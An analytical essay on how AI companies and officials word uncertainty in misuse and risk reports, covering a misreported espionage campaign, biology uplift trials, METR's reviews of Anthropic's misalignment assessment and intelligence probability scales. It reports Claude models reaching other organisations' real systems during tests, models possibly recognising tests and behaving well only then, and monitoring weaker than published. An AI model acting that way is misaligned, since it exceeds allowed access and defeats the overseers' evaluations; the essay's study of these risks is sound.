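Anthropic's summary post originally stated that Claude had made "thousands of requests per second" at the peak of the attack. The next day, Anthropic corrected this to thousands of requests, "often multiple per second", and added a dated note explaining the change. The full report had already described the rate as "multiple operations per second", so readers could have spotted the mistake by comparing the two documents.

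It was a big mistake, because Claude would have made 7.2 million requests an hour at 2,000 a second, but only 10,800 at three a second.

Fortune (2025) used the corrected wording in an article dated 14 November. Bell's column for SC Media, written within a day of the announcement, still quotes the original rate. Bell argued from that rate that so many requests would have been expensive, and asked how the group had paid for them and avoided detection at first. Both questions are much less puzzling at a few requests a second. A reader who finds the column today can't tell from it that part of its argument depends on a number Anthropic withdrew.

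Another website hosts a copy of the full report as Anthropic first published it. The copy gives the correct request rate, but it states the Chinese attribution without the "high confidence" qualifier from the summary post. Someone who reads only that copy won't learn that the attribution was a judgement.

Other writers introduced errors of their own:

- CyberScoop's article begins by stating that, according to Anthropic, the group used Claude to breach at least 30 organisations. Anthropic had said that the group targeted about 30 and got into a handful.
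- heise online told readers that Anthropic had reported preventing the attack, which leaves out the successful intrusions.
- TechRadar described the attacks as "fully AI-orchestrated".
- Lee, in *The AI-Powered Attack That Breaks Our Detection Model*, wrote of about 30 US targets in an article on the congressional hearing. Graham's testimony had described foreign governments and global companies.
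- Malpedia's *GTG-1002*, an entry in a reference work on malware and hacking groups, gives the campaign a length of 18 months and a focus on military and energy data. Neither detail is in Anthropic's report, and Graham testified that the company had detected the campaign within two weeks of the first confirmed attack.

People who repeated claims about AI incidents tended to keep the numbers and dramatic words but drop the qualifiers. "Targeted 30" easily becomes "breached 30" when the number of breaches is missing or appears elsewhere. A claim that gives both numbers together, such as "attacked 30 and got into four", is much harder to misquote.

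### Grading influence operations

Anthropic judges the reach of influence operations with the Breakout Scale, which Ben Nimmo created in 2020. The scale grades an operation by its effect, regardless of what its operators wanted or how much they produced. In Category Two, the content appears on several platforms without spreading beyond the operation's own network, or spreads between communities on a single platform. An operation reaches Category Four when its content crosses from social media into other media such as the press or radio, and Category Six when it leads to violence, a call for violence or a change in policy.

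OpenAI used the scale in May 2024 to grade five covert operations that had used its models. Some had links to Russia, China or Iran, and all tried to deceive people, but none scored above Category Two. Readers could see that the operators meant harm and that few real people had noticed the operations. Without the grades, an accurate list of countries, languages and fake accounts could easily have led readers to think the operations were succeeding.

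The French advertising agency's fake news network also shows why a grade helps. Anthropic put it in Category Two, a less alarming grade than one might expect for a network that targeted six continents and had more than 250 fake accounts posting comments on X.

The November 2025 espionage report had no comparable grade for the attack's effect. Readers learned that the attackers wanted intelligence and that AI had done 80–90% of the tactical work, but little about what the attackers had obtained. Many readers treated the percentage as a measure of how serious the attack was. In the September 2026 report, Anthropic warned that autonomy and harm are different, and noted that people had directed every step of some of the most serious break-ins.

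A reach grade doesn't show how far an operation could have spread. Anthropic shut the French network's account down early, so its Category Two grade reflects only how far the content had spread by then. A high grade also doesn't show that AI was responsible for the reach. The Russian operation in the Central African Republic was graded Category Four because of a radio station that the Wagner Group, a Russian mercenary company, had founded in 2017. The station could have reached the same listeners with scripts written by people.

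## Saying that a danger is absent, low or not ruled out

It is harder to show that nobody has asked a model for malware than that someone has, because a single log can only show the latter. Companies and agencies still have to tell people that something hasn't happened or probably won't, and readers easily confuse the different ways of saying so. For example, the invented company from the hospital case might want to know whether anyone has used its model to attack power stations.

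| Statement | When it is true |
|---|---|
| "We found no evidence of such attacks." | Whenever nothing has turned up, even if nobody looked |
| "We searched in a way that would have found them." | Only if the search had a high chance of detecting an attack |
| "The risk of such attacks is low." | Only if serious harm is improbable given everything known about the model, its users and its safeguards |
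| "We can't rule out such attacks." | Whenever their probability is above some level, which companies often leave unstated |

How much "no evidence" should reassure anyone depends on the search. Let *p* be the probability of an attack before the search, and *d* the chance that the search would detect an attack if there had been one. If the search finds nothing, the probability becomes:

*p × (1 − d) / (p × (1 − d) + 1 − p)*

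If the company starts with a 10% probability that an attack occurred and its search would catch only one attack in ten, finding nothing lowers the probability to 9.1%. Finding nothing lowers it to 5.3% if the search would catch half of all attacks, and to about 0.6% if it would catch 95%. The company could truthfully publish "we found no evidence" after any of these searches.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes an example of this problem. During security tests that were supposed to be simulated, a misconfiguration connected Claude models to the open internet, and they gained access to other organisations' real systems. In July 2026 the company searched about 141,000 transcripts and reported three incidents. The search missed a set of transcripts that also involved internet access. Staff found these in August while preparing material for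 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and discovered a fourth incident.

Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as severe.

Checking whether a search finds the known cases again is useful, but four cases make a small test. A search with only a 47% chance of catching each incident would still find all four about one time in 20. The four were also alike in that they all happened in tests built by the same partner, and the search might do worse on other kinds of incident. Planting a few hundred fake incidents of many kinds among the transcripts would give a much better estimate of what the search misses.

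### What a clean test excludes

Suppose testers ask a model for help with an attack 300 times and it refuses every time. If the model's true failure rate is *p*, the chance of *n* refusals in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which a clean run this long would happen only 5% of the time:

*(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n*

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. After 300 trials without a failure, the failure rate could still be as high as about 1%, and lowering that bound to 0.1% takes 3,000 trials. If users make 50,000 such requests, a 1% failure rate would mean 500 harmful answers.

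The formula assumes that the trials are independent and that the testers notice every failure. If they used ten wordings 30 times each, and the model always responds the same way to a given wording, they have only ten independent trials and an upper bound of about 26%. If their grading catches only half the failures, the bound for 300 independent trials doubles to 2%. An attacker also keeps trying wordings until one works, rather than picking them at random.

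A model can also fail a test of dangerous skills because the testers didn't bring out its full ability. Stein-Perlman (2025) gives several examples in *AI companies’ eval reports mostly don’t support their claims*. Google DeepMind reported a score of about 0.15 on a test of AI research skills, then recalculated it at about 0.72 after allowing the model several attempts. Other researchers repeated some of Meta's hacking tests with better methods and raised the score on one set from 5% to 100%. Stein-Perlman notes that Meta was right that its model didn't have dangerous hacking abilities, even though its tests hadn't shown this.

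When researchers compare two groups of people, statistical power is the equivalent of the search's detection rate. It is the chance that a study would detect an effect of a given size if the effect were real. A study with 30% power to detect a doubling of risk would miss that doubling 70% of the time, so "we found no significant difference" would be weak evidence that the risk had not doubled.

### GPT-4 and biological threats

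In January 2024, OpenAI published *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation*, an early attempt to measure whether a chatbot helps people plan a biological attack. The study involved 50 biology experts with doctorates and laboratory experience, and 50 people who had taken at least one university biology course. OpenAI randomly gave half of each group internet access only and the other half GPT-4 as well. The experts who were given GPT-4 used a version that answered dangerous questions instead of refusing them.

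Every participant wrote answers to five tasks, one for each stage from choosing an agent to releasing it. Graders who didn't know which participants had used GPT-4 marked the answers out of 10. On average, experts with GPT-4 scored 0.88 points higher for accuracy and 0.82 points higher for completeness than experts without it. For students, the differences were 0.25 and 0.41 points.

None of these differences was statistically significant, because OpenAI used a strict threshold set by the Bonferroni correction. A researcher who runs 20 tests at the usual 5% level can expect about one false positive even if there are no real differences. The correction guards against this by dividing the 5% by the number of tests, so with ten tests each result is tested at the 0.5% level. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that if it had tested only total accuracy, without the correction, the difference would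 have been significant.

OpenAI concluded that GPT-4 gave "at most a mild uplift". Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, objected that the study's correction for multiple comparisons is meant for researchers who try many and report whichever one works. This study had one obvious question, whether a chatbot makes people more accurate, so Marcus thought OpenAI had used the wrong test and under-reported the risk.

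A stricter threshold makes a real effect easier to miss. If GPT-4 really raised scores by 0.7 of a standard deviation, a fairly large effect, a one-sided test at the 5% level with 25 people in each half of a group would detect it about 79% of the time. At the 0.5% level, the test would detect it only about 43% of the time.

Marcus's other arguments are weaker. On the task about formulating a pathogen, four of the 25 experts with GPT-4 reached the study's level of concern, a score of at least 8 out of 10, as did one of the 25 without it. Marcus read this as GPT-4 making experts four times as likely to succeed, but chance alone would produce a gap at least that large in the same direction about 17% of the time. He also pointed out that on each of the five tasks, more experts reached that level with GPT-4 than without it, and compared this to five coins landing the same way up. But the same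 50 people did all five tasks, so if the GPT-4 group happened to include better biologists, it would tend to do better on every task.

OpenAI acknowledged that the study could detect only very large effects, and that standard statistics guard against false positives even though a missed danger might do much more harm. But its phrase "at most" implies an upper limit, which a non-significant result can't provide. If the experts' 0.88-point increase had only just reached significance in a simple one-sided test, the 95% upper bound would be about twice that, or 1.8 points. Nobody could say whether 1.8 points was mild, because OpenAI also wrote that it didn't know how large an increase would be dangerous.

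A newsletter item, *GPT-4 Biothreat Risk is Low*, went further and claimed in its headline that the study had found GPT-4 "no more risky than online search". OpenAI could have made this misreading less likely by writing, "Experts scored 0.88 points higher with GPT-4. Our study was too small to tell whether this was chance, and we don't know what increase would be dangerous."

### The laboratory trials

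Writing a good plan doesn't show that someone could carry it out. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested practical laboratory work in the summer of 2025. They gave 153 people with little laboratory experience up to 39 four-hour sessions to complete tasks resembling the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence, using a virus common in gene therapy. They randomly assigned 76 people to internet access only and 77 to internet access plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the safety classifiers that normally block dangerous answers.

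Only four people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five without it (6.6%). The researchers had planned for success rates of 40.4% and 18.8%, respectively. With so few successes, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

On the smaller steps, however, people with AI did somewhat better. In the cell culture task, 68.8% of those with AI succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without. Across four of the tasks, people with AI were further along at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. Hong and colleagues combined the results of all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

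This interval supports a more useful claim than "no significant difference". For novices using mid-2025 models, AI probably didn't increase success on a typical task by more than about 2.6 times. It might have doubled success, or slightly reduced it. The researchers chose the combined analysis after the main one was uninformative, so it deserves slightly less trust, but other statistical models gave similar results.

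The upper limit applies only to the people and systems in the trial. An expert, a team or a novice with more practice at using AI might get much more out of the same model. Many participants struggled to get correct DNA sequences from the models, a weakness that newer or more specialised systems may not share. Hong and colleagues caution against using their results as an estimate of the worst case. The trial also left out buying materials and setting up a laboratory, so it doesn't show that a novice could do the whole job.

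Computer-based tests are faster to run and don't need a laboratory. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) used eight sets of tasks. Ten people from non-scientific backgrounds answered the written questions, and 47 people with scientific backgrounds did the coding and agentic tasks. A large effect in such a study would show that AI helps novices answer hard questions, and a small one might suggest that they gain little even before they reach the laboratory. Neither result would show how many novices could do laboratory work such as keeping cells alive.

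### When a company can't rule a danger out

AI companies often test whether a model has a basic skill it would need to help with a serious attack. A model that lacks the skill can't help much, but a model that has it may or may not be dangerous. As models improve and pass more of these tests, companies lose their grounds for saying the models are safe, but they don't gain proof that the models are dangerous.

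In May 2025, Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4 stronger protections against helping with biological and other weapons of mass destruction, and tighter security to prevent theft of the model. It hadn't established that Opus 4 was dangerous enough to need them, but could no longer rule this out as it had for earlier models. In June, Fortune reported that OpenAI expected successors to its o3 model to reach the company's high-risk level for biology. In July, OpenAI similarly treated its ChatGPT agent as high-risk, although it had no definitive evidence that the agent could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI had already rejected the idea that it could "wait and see" whether an attack happened before deciding on its safeguards.

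Both decisions follow the same rule as suspending an account on suspicion. Suppose unnecessary safeguards do 1 unit of harm, mostly by blocking legitimate biologists, and leaving safeguards off a dangerous model does 99. The company should then add them if it thinks the chance that its model is dangerous is above 1%. At 3%, it should add them even though it is 97% sure they aren't needed. So adding safeguards doesn't mean the company has found its model dangerous.

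"We can't rule it out" is true whether the chance of danger is 3% or 60%, so a company that uses the phrase should explain what would have ruled the danger out. Stein-Perlman found that companies mostly didn't do this. OpenAI wrote that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices to create known biological threats, without explaining how it had reached this view or what results would change it. Its o3 model had matched or beaten human experts on three of the four tests it reported, which doesn't look like evidence of safety. For an earlier model, Anthropic had stopped treating one biology test as a valid way to rule out danger because the scores were too high. In its next report, it wrote only that its new models were below the threshold on that test.

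Once a company adds safeguards, its claim that the risk is low depends on whether those safeguards work. The biological weapons classifiers that Anthropic introduced in May 2025 didn't cover some of its contractors' chats until April 2026. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* called this the most serious disclosure in the company's August 2026 risk report. According to a blog post on the report, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic hadn't noticed the gap earlier and, after finding it, raised its risk rating for known types of chemical and biological weapons, though no higher than "low".

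By October 2026 Anthropic was making a stronger claim about biology. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces a reply to a critic in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had strong safeguards because of "concerning results in bio uplift trials". Unlike "can't rule it out", "concerning results" implies that the trials found something. To judge how concerning the results were, a reader would need to know at least the size of the effect, the range of uncertainty and who took part.

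### METR's review of a "low" risk

Anthropic's August report also covered misalignment, the possibility that a model pursues goals its developers didn't intend. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) had called the risk that misalignment would contribute to a catastrophe "very low, but not fully negligible". Anthropic still rated the risk "very low" in February 2026, but raised it to "low" in August.

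Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues for the new rating with a series of claims graded by likelihood. One is that severe misalignment across a wide range of situations is "very unlikely" to exist without the company knowing. Anthropic bases this on its experience of earlier models, experiments in which it deliberately trained models badly, its knowledge of how it trained the current ones, and a direct assessment of their behaviour. From each of these, it concludes that such misalignment is "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely".

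Several moderate reasons can add up to a strong one, but only if they could fail separately. Suppose someone thinks a model is 50% likely to be misaligned, and any one of four pieces of evidence would lower that to 25%. If the four are independent, together they lower it to about 1.2%. If they would all fail for the same reason, such as the model recognising tests and behaving well in them, together they lower it only to 25%. Anthropic lists as one of the report's limitations that models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

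METR staff reviewed this argument in October (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low. Their main reason was that the models weren't yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They relied much less on Anthropic's safeguards or its success in training the models to behave well.

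How long a low risk rating holds depends on the reason for it. If a model is harmless because it was trained well, a more capable model trained the same way may be harmless too, but if it is harmless because it isn't capable enough to do damage, the next model might not be harmless. If a company says the risk is low without giving the reason, readers can't tell whether the claim will still hold in six months.

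Jurkovic and colleagues also judged the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They weren't confident that its methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Their review was fairly brief and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal report, so they couldn't check the underlying data.

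Someone can agree with a conclusion and still reject the argument for it. A doctor may think a patient probably doesn't have cancer because the patient is 25, but also think the scan was too blurry to show a tumour. The doctor's opinion is some comfort, but nobody should write "scan clear" in the patient's notes. Reporting only that METR agreed with the conclusion would be much the same mistake, while quoting only "far from adequate" would suggest that METR thought the risk was high.

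METR made a similar distinction about a different danger, that AI might speed up research so much that people can no longer manage it safely. In May, METR (2026) said that Anthropic's February report didn't adequately support its claim that catastrophic risk from automated research was "very low". In November it published a *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), this time with extensive access to unpublished data. It agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Crossing that threshold would give the company reason to prepare for a catastrophe even if the current risk was low.

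Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, doubts that anyone can yet put a confident upper limit on the risk of losing control of AI, even for the next few months. There are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control, and a model may score well on alignment tests only because training taught it to do well on them. Under those conditions, a company can reasonably report "low" as its best guess, but it shouldn't present that guess as a measurement.

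### The outages of November 2026

Officials face the same choice of words but have much less time to investigate. Technology failures disrupted the United States on every weekday from Thursday 12 November to Tuesday 17 November 2026. They included a nationwide halt to air travel, a Microsoft outage that affected email, and a temporary failure of a National Security Agency network. Many people suspected a cyberattack.

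On the Tuesday evening, hours after the agency's network had failed, Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, reported no signs of a cyberattack, according to ABC News' *National intelligence director says no signs of cyberattack amid tech outage concerns* (2026). The next morning, the White House said in *No Indication of a Cyberattack* (2026) that the administration saw "no indication" of a coordinated cyberattack, state-sponsored activity or a malign actor behind the outages.

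The claim became firmer in the press. Chiacu, Alper and Stone (2026), in *As criticism mounts, Trump administration says tech outages not coordinated*, reported Clayton as saying that the disruptions "were not" a coordinated or state-sponsored attack. Williams (2026), in *FBI Finds No Cyberattacks Behind Widespread Tech Outages*, used both versions on one page, with "were not linked to cyberattacks" in the headline above the article and "found no evidence" directly below it. By Wednesday evening, ABC News' *What to know about recent tech outages spurring cyberattack fears* (2026) reported that officials "insist the outages were not caused by cyberattacks".

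Saying that outages were not coordinated is different from saying that they were not attacks, because five unrelated criminals could have caused five outages. A statement on the day of a failure that there is "no indication" of an attack is also a modest claim, because careful intruders hide their tracks and investigators can take weeks to find them.

Speaking on Wednesday was still sensible, because silence would have encouraged rumours and most outages have ordinary causes. Officials could have avoided much of the ambiguity by adding when they expected to know more and what they had checked, for example: "We have examined three of the five failures and found ordinary faults. We are still examining the other two."

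Less than a week later, ABC News' *US officials say recent tech outages caused by push to fix vulnerabilities* (2026) reported that officials now blamed the rush to repair security flaws. Evidence of a different cause is usually a stronger argument against an attack than a lack of evidence for one, because it explains why the systems failed. But that explanation has to cover each outage. A botched repair at one bank doesn't explain a failure at an airline, and an intruder might exploit the confusion a repair causes.

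L'Aquila gave officials good reason to be careful about reassuring people, but the consequences were different here. Passengers who believed there had been a cyberattack could do little to protect themselves, while security teams could check their systems for intruders, so the teams had more need to know whether "no indication" followed a thorough search.

### Waiting for proof of harm

Evidence too weak to show that a danger is absent is often too weak to show that it is present. Some people conclude that governments should hold off regulating AI until they have solid evidence of harm, a position often called evidence-based AI policy. They reasonably object to the argument "we can't rule it out", because nobody can rule out most imaginable disasters, and a government that acted on every one would do a lot of damage. OpenAI's 2024 study gives them some support, because it found that instructions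 for dangerous biology were already easy to find online while bioterrorism remained rare, so lack of information probably wasn't the main obstacle.

The opposite worry is that demanding proof can delay the work that would produce it. Much of the evidence about AI misuse is in companies' logs. If a legislature won't require companies to report incidents until someone shows that incidents are common, it may wait a long time, because outsiders can't count incidents without the reports. An industry that wants to avoid rules can then call for more research indefinitely, as tobacco companies did for decades.

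Proof also requires large studies and a lot of time. If about 6.6% of novices succeed without AI, researchers would need roughly 500 participants for an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of that rate, more than three times as many as Hong and colleagues had. Their trial lasted eight weeks, during which OpenAI and Anthropic both released new models, and they published the results six months after it ended. A legislator who waited for those results would have learned about models that people were already replacing. Larger studies can also spread dangerous knowledge, and OpenAI kept its 2024 study small to limit how many people learned about making biological threats.

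Cotra is concerned that people are already discussing how outsiders could verify companies' safety claims, although companies rarely make claims that anyone could clearly verify or refute. On that view, it is premature to ask for proof before doing anything, because nobody has agreed on what would count as proof.

Much of this disagreement disappears if rules that gather evidence have a lower threshold than rules that restrict AI. Suppose a duty to report incidents would do 1 unit of harm if a danger is imaginary and prevent 19 if it is real, while a ban on the product would do 30 units of harm in the first case and prevent 70 in the second. By the threshold formula, a government should require reports once the danger is more than 5% likely, but ban the product only above 30%. At 10%, it should require reports and leave the product on sale.

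Compulsory reporting will sharply increase the number of known incidents even if nothing has become more dangerous, and someone will probably cite the increase as the missing proof of harm. A government can guard against this by collecting usage figures from the start, and by saying in advance what rate of harm would justify a restriction and what rate would justify dropping the reporting rule. Companies would then know what evidence could clear them, and couldn't keep asking for a larger study whenever the results went against them.

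## Wording confidence, and what readers and the press make of it

"We can't rule it out" fits a 3% chance as well as a 60% one, and "may", "possible" and "suspected" aren't much clearer. Intelligence agencies and climate scientists have faced this problem for decades and have tried to solve it by agreeing on what their words mean.

### Three scales

American intelligence analysts follow *Analytic Standards* (2015), a directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence better known as ICD 203. The directive ties seven degrees of likelihood to ranges of probability. The UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025) describes a similar "probability yardstick" for British analysts. *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) sets out a third scale for the UN's climate panel.

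| US intelligence | British intelligence | Climate panel (IPCC) |
|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance: 1–5% | Remote chance: up to about 5% | Exceptionally unlikely: 0–1% |
| Very unlikely: 5–20% | Highly unlikely: 10–20% | Very unlikely: 0–10% |
| Unlikely: 20–45% | Unlikely: 25–35% | Unlikely: 0–33% |
| Roughly even chance: 45–55% | Realistic possibility: 40% to just under 50% | About as likely as not: 33–66% |
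| Likely: 55–80% | Likely: 55–75% | Likely: 66–100% |
| Very likely: 80–95% | Highly likely: 80–90% | Very likely: 90–100% |
| Almost certain: 95–99% | Almost certain: 95% to just under 100% | Virtually certain: 99–100% |

The same probability word can mean different things on different scales. A 15% chance is "very unlikely" on the American intelligence scale but "unlikely" on the IPCC's. A 60% chance is "likely" on both the American and British intelligence scales but "about as likely as not" on the IPCC's. The IPCC's bands also overlap, so anything "very likely" is "likely" too. The British scale has gaps between its bands and no term for exactly 50%. If a company writes "likely" without naming a scale, its readers have to guess what probability it means.

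Some public reports use these scales too. According to a UK government news story, Britain's Defence Intelligence uses a fixed set of terms for likelihood in the assessments of the war in Ukraine that it publishes on social media.

All three systems treat confidence separately from likelihood. British analysts rate their confidence high, moderate or low, depending on how good the information is, how rigorously they have examined it, and how complex and changeable the situation is. They also explain where the remaining uncertainty comes from and, where they can, how to reduce it. The IPCC grades the evidence as limited, medium or robust and the agreement about it as low, medium or high, then combines the two grades into one of five levels of confidence.

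ICD 203 forbids analysts from putting a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence. A hurried reader of "We have high confidence that an attack is unlikely", for example, may remember only "high confidence" and "attack".

In a paper that dates from 2019 but became public five years later, researchers at the National Intelligence University (2024), which educates US intelligence officers, traced the rule to readers' complaints. Senior officials had found confidence statements confusing, so in 2013 Robert Cardillo, a deputy director of national intelligence, told some analysts to put likelihood and confidence in separate statements. ICD 203 adopted the rule in 2015. Even then, agencies disagreed about what the confidence levels meant, and analysts seemed to choose "moderate" by default.

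The researchers also pointed out that the two measures aren't fully independent. An analyst can sensibly call an invasion probable and have moderate confidence in that judgement, but "almost certain" with "low confidence" makes no sense. Some arithmetic helps to explain this. Low confidence means that new evidence could easily change the estimate. But an analyst who expects to be less sure tomorrow, on average, should already be less sure today, so today's estimate has to equal the average of tomorrow's possible estimates. Suppose an analyst is 97% sure, and new evidence will either lower that to 50% or raise it to 100%. If *x* is the chance of the drop, then:

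*0.97 = 0.50x + 1.00(1 − x), which gives x = 0.06*

To be consistent, the analyst must put the chance of such a drop at 6% or less. By the same calculation, an analyst who is 70% sure can put the chance of dropping to 50% as high as 60%. It is therefore reasonable to say "likely, with low confidence."

### One sentence on each scale

Suppose a company has written in a misuse report, "A foreign government may have been behind the attacks on the hospitals." Its investigators think this is 70% likely. Their main evidence is that the attackers used servers that a state hacking group had used a year earlier, but other criminals could have rented those servers since. Using the three systems, the company might write:

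- **US:** "A foreign government was probably behind the attacks. We have low confidence in this judgement, because it depends on servers that other groups could also have rented."
- **British:** "It is likely that a foreign government was behind the attacks. Our confidence is low because other groups could have rented the same servers. The rental records would help us settle this."
- **IPCC:** "There is limited evidence that a foreign government was behind the attacks, and medium agreement among our investigators about what it means."

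The IPCC version gives no probability because the guidance generally reserves likelihood terms for high-confidence findings. This rule is sensible for a scientific assessment that governments will use for years. But the intelligence versions are more useful to a hospital deciding how much to spend on its defences, because it needs a probability to compare with its threshold.

Agreement is also less informative within one company than in climate science. Three investigators who have read the same logs may agree because they share a blind spot. Mastrandrea and colleagues advise authors to write down their own estimates before discussing them, because groups tend to converge on one view and become overconfident in it. A company's investigators could do the same in ten minutes.

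The article *Confident, likely, or both* notes that the IPCC had not updated its system for wording confidence since 2010, despite criticism that authors applied it inconsistently and that the differences between its scales were unclear.

ICD 203 has two other rules that would improve many misuse reports. The first is that analysts should not avoid difficult judgements just to reduce the risk of being wrong, which is a useful check on companies that hedge everything. The second is that they should distinguish what they know from what they infer. Anthropic did this well in its September 2026 account of a Russian project to build a swarm of armed drones. It had seen the developers load software onto real hardware. It "assessed" that they were a small freelance team rather than a state body, and said it couldn't verify their claims of government funding.

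### What readers take the words to mean

A scale works only if readers understand it as the writer does. Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change*, asked 223 people to interpret sentences from an IPCC report. The participants' interpretations differed significantly from the official definitions, even when they could consult them.

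Budescu and other colleagues repeated the work in 24 countries and 17 languages in 2014. People generally took the terms to mean probabilities closer to 50% than the IPCC intended, which makes "very unlikely" dangers sound too alarming and "very likely" ones not alarming enough. Adding the numerical range to each term brought people's interpretations closer to the intended meaning.

It also matters where the numbers appear. *Verbal probabilities* (Wintle, Fraser and colleagues, 2019) tested the ICD 203 terms on 924 people. Without numbers, people's interpretations matched the official ranges 32% of the time on average. With the range in brackets right after the term, they matched 66% of the time. Putting the ranges in a pop-up box or a table that readers could open made little difference. Defining "likely" in an appendix therefore does little to help a company's readers, and even less to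 help people who read the sentence in a newspaper.

David Mandel, a psychologist who studies intelligence analysis, doubts that words for probability are needed. In *Facilitating sender-receiver agreement in communicated probabilities*, Mandel and Irwin (2021) compared words, numbers, and both together in an experiment with 1,202 people. Numbers alone communicated the intended probability better than words alone, and adding words to the numbers gave no further benefit.

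British analysts use words because a figure such as 55% can look more precise than the evidence behind it. The 80.83% in the ransomware paper showed that this is a fair concern, but a company can address it by giving a range. "Between 55% and 80%" doesn't imply much precision, and it is still much clearer than "likely".

Confidence terms seem to cause even more trouble. Irwin and Mandel (2023), in *Communicating uncertainty in national security intelligence*, ran two experiments with 481 and 624 people, including 41 intelligence analysts in the first. They asked people to turn statements with different confidence levels into estimates with upper and lower limits. Higher confidence affected the estimate itself more than the gap between the limits, when it should mainly have narrowed the gap. People were therefore treating "high confidence" partly as another way of saying "very probable". Both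 the analysts and the members of the public made this mistake.

Irwin and Mandel asked people for a best estimate, a lower limit and an upper limit at different points in the experiment. About a quarter of the analysts and more than half of the others also contradicted themselves on "likely" and "unlikely". For example, someone's best estimate could be above their own upper limit.

When Anthropic expressed "high confidence" in its November 2025 attribution to China, many readers probably took this to mean a probability of 90% or more. A company that means this can write "we are at least 90% sure". If it means only that its evidence is good, it can describe the evidence.

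### Whether admitting uncertainty costs trust

Some communicators fear that people will trust them less if they admit they are unsure. Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020) tested this in five experiments with 5,780 people, reported in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*. Topics included immigration and global warming, and one experiment ran on the BBC News website.

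People noticed the uncertainty, but their trust in the numbers and in the source fell only slightly. It fell mostly when the uncertainty was expressed in words, such as a remark that the true figure could be somewhat higher or lower, and less when it was given as a numerical range. Anthropic's estimate that a hacktivist stole 12 to 26 gigabytes is therefore a good way to express uncertainty in public, and probably reduces trust less than "a significant but uncertain amount" would.

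These results should reassure a company that is unsure how many accounts an attacker used. They are less informative about accusations, because the experiments dealt with facts and figures on public issues. A reader may react differently when a company with something to sell says it is 70% sure that a particular government attacked a hospital.

### From press release to news story

Most people learn about misuse reports from the news, so a company's careful wording helps them only if journalists keep it. The best evidence on whether journalists do comes from health research.

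*The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases* (Sumner and colleagues, 2014) compared 462 press releases from 20 British universities with the research papers behind them and the 668 news stories that resulted. It looked for three kinds of exaggeration: advice that went further than the paper's, claims of cause and effect that did the same, and claims about people based on research in animals.

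| Exaggeration | Share of press releases | Share of news stories, if the press release exaggerated | Share of news stories, if it didn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | 40% | 58% | 17% |
| Cause and effect | 33% | 81% | 18% |
| Animals to people | 36% | 86% | 10% |

Much of the exaggeration in the news was therefore already in the universities' press releases. Exaggerated releases didn't clearly get more coverage, so the universities gained little from them.

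This study was observational, so it can't establish that the press releases caused the exaggeration in the news. Journalists may have exaggerated the same findings independently, for the same reasons as press officers. *Claims of causality in health news* (Adams and colleagues, 2019) therefore used a randomised trial, with 312 press releases from nine press offices. In some releases, the researchers matched the headline and main claims to the evidence, with strong wording for experiments and cautious wording for studies that had found only a correlation. To others, they added an explicit statement about whether the study could show cause and effect. A third group got both changes, and a control group got neither. The researchers then checked 2,257 news stories.

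Comparing the stories by assigned group showed little clear effect on the news. Headlines matched the evidence 56% of the time when the researchers had assigned the press release to have matching claims and 52% when they hadn't, a small but statistically significant difference. The stories' main claims matched the evidence 62% and 60% of the time, a difference that could easily have been chance. Explicit statements about causation appeared in 15% of stories when the researchers had assigned one to the press release and in 10% when they hadn't, but this difference wasn't significant either.

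One reason is that the groups ended up much alike. Press offices had started to write more cautiously on their own, including in releases that were supposed to stay unchanged. If 60% of the releases in one group and 50% in the other had cautious headlines, and a cautious headline made news headlines 28 percentage points more accurate, the groups would differ by only 2.8 points.

Adams and colleagues therefore also compared press releases by what they actually contained, and found much larger differences. News headlines matched the evidence 60% of the time when the press release did, and 32% when it didn't. For main claims, the figures were 67% and 39%. When the press release had an explicit caveat, 20% of the stories had one too, and when it didn't, none did. But this comparison wasn't randomised, so it has the same weakness as the earlier observational study.

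In the trial's most useful null result, 55% of press releases got into the news whether or not the researchers had assigned them to have matching claims. This gives little support to press officers who worry that caution will reduce their coverage, though a small loss is still possible.

Even when a press release had an explicit caveat, four out of five stories left it out. But when the release's own claims matched the evidence, so did the main claims in about two-thirds of stories. If the same is true of AI misuse, a company should qualify its claims in the headline and first sentence, because few people will see a disclaimer further down.

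### The biological cases of September 2026

Anthropic's September 2026 report expresses caution mainly in disclaimers. Its biology section describes five cases in which scientists used Claude for research with both peaceful and military applications.

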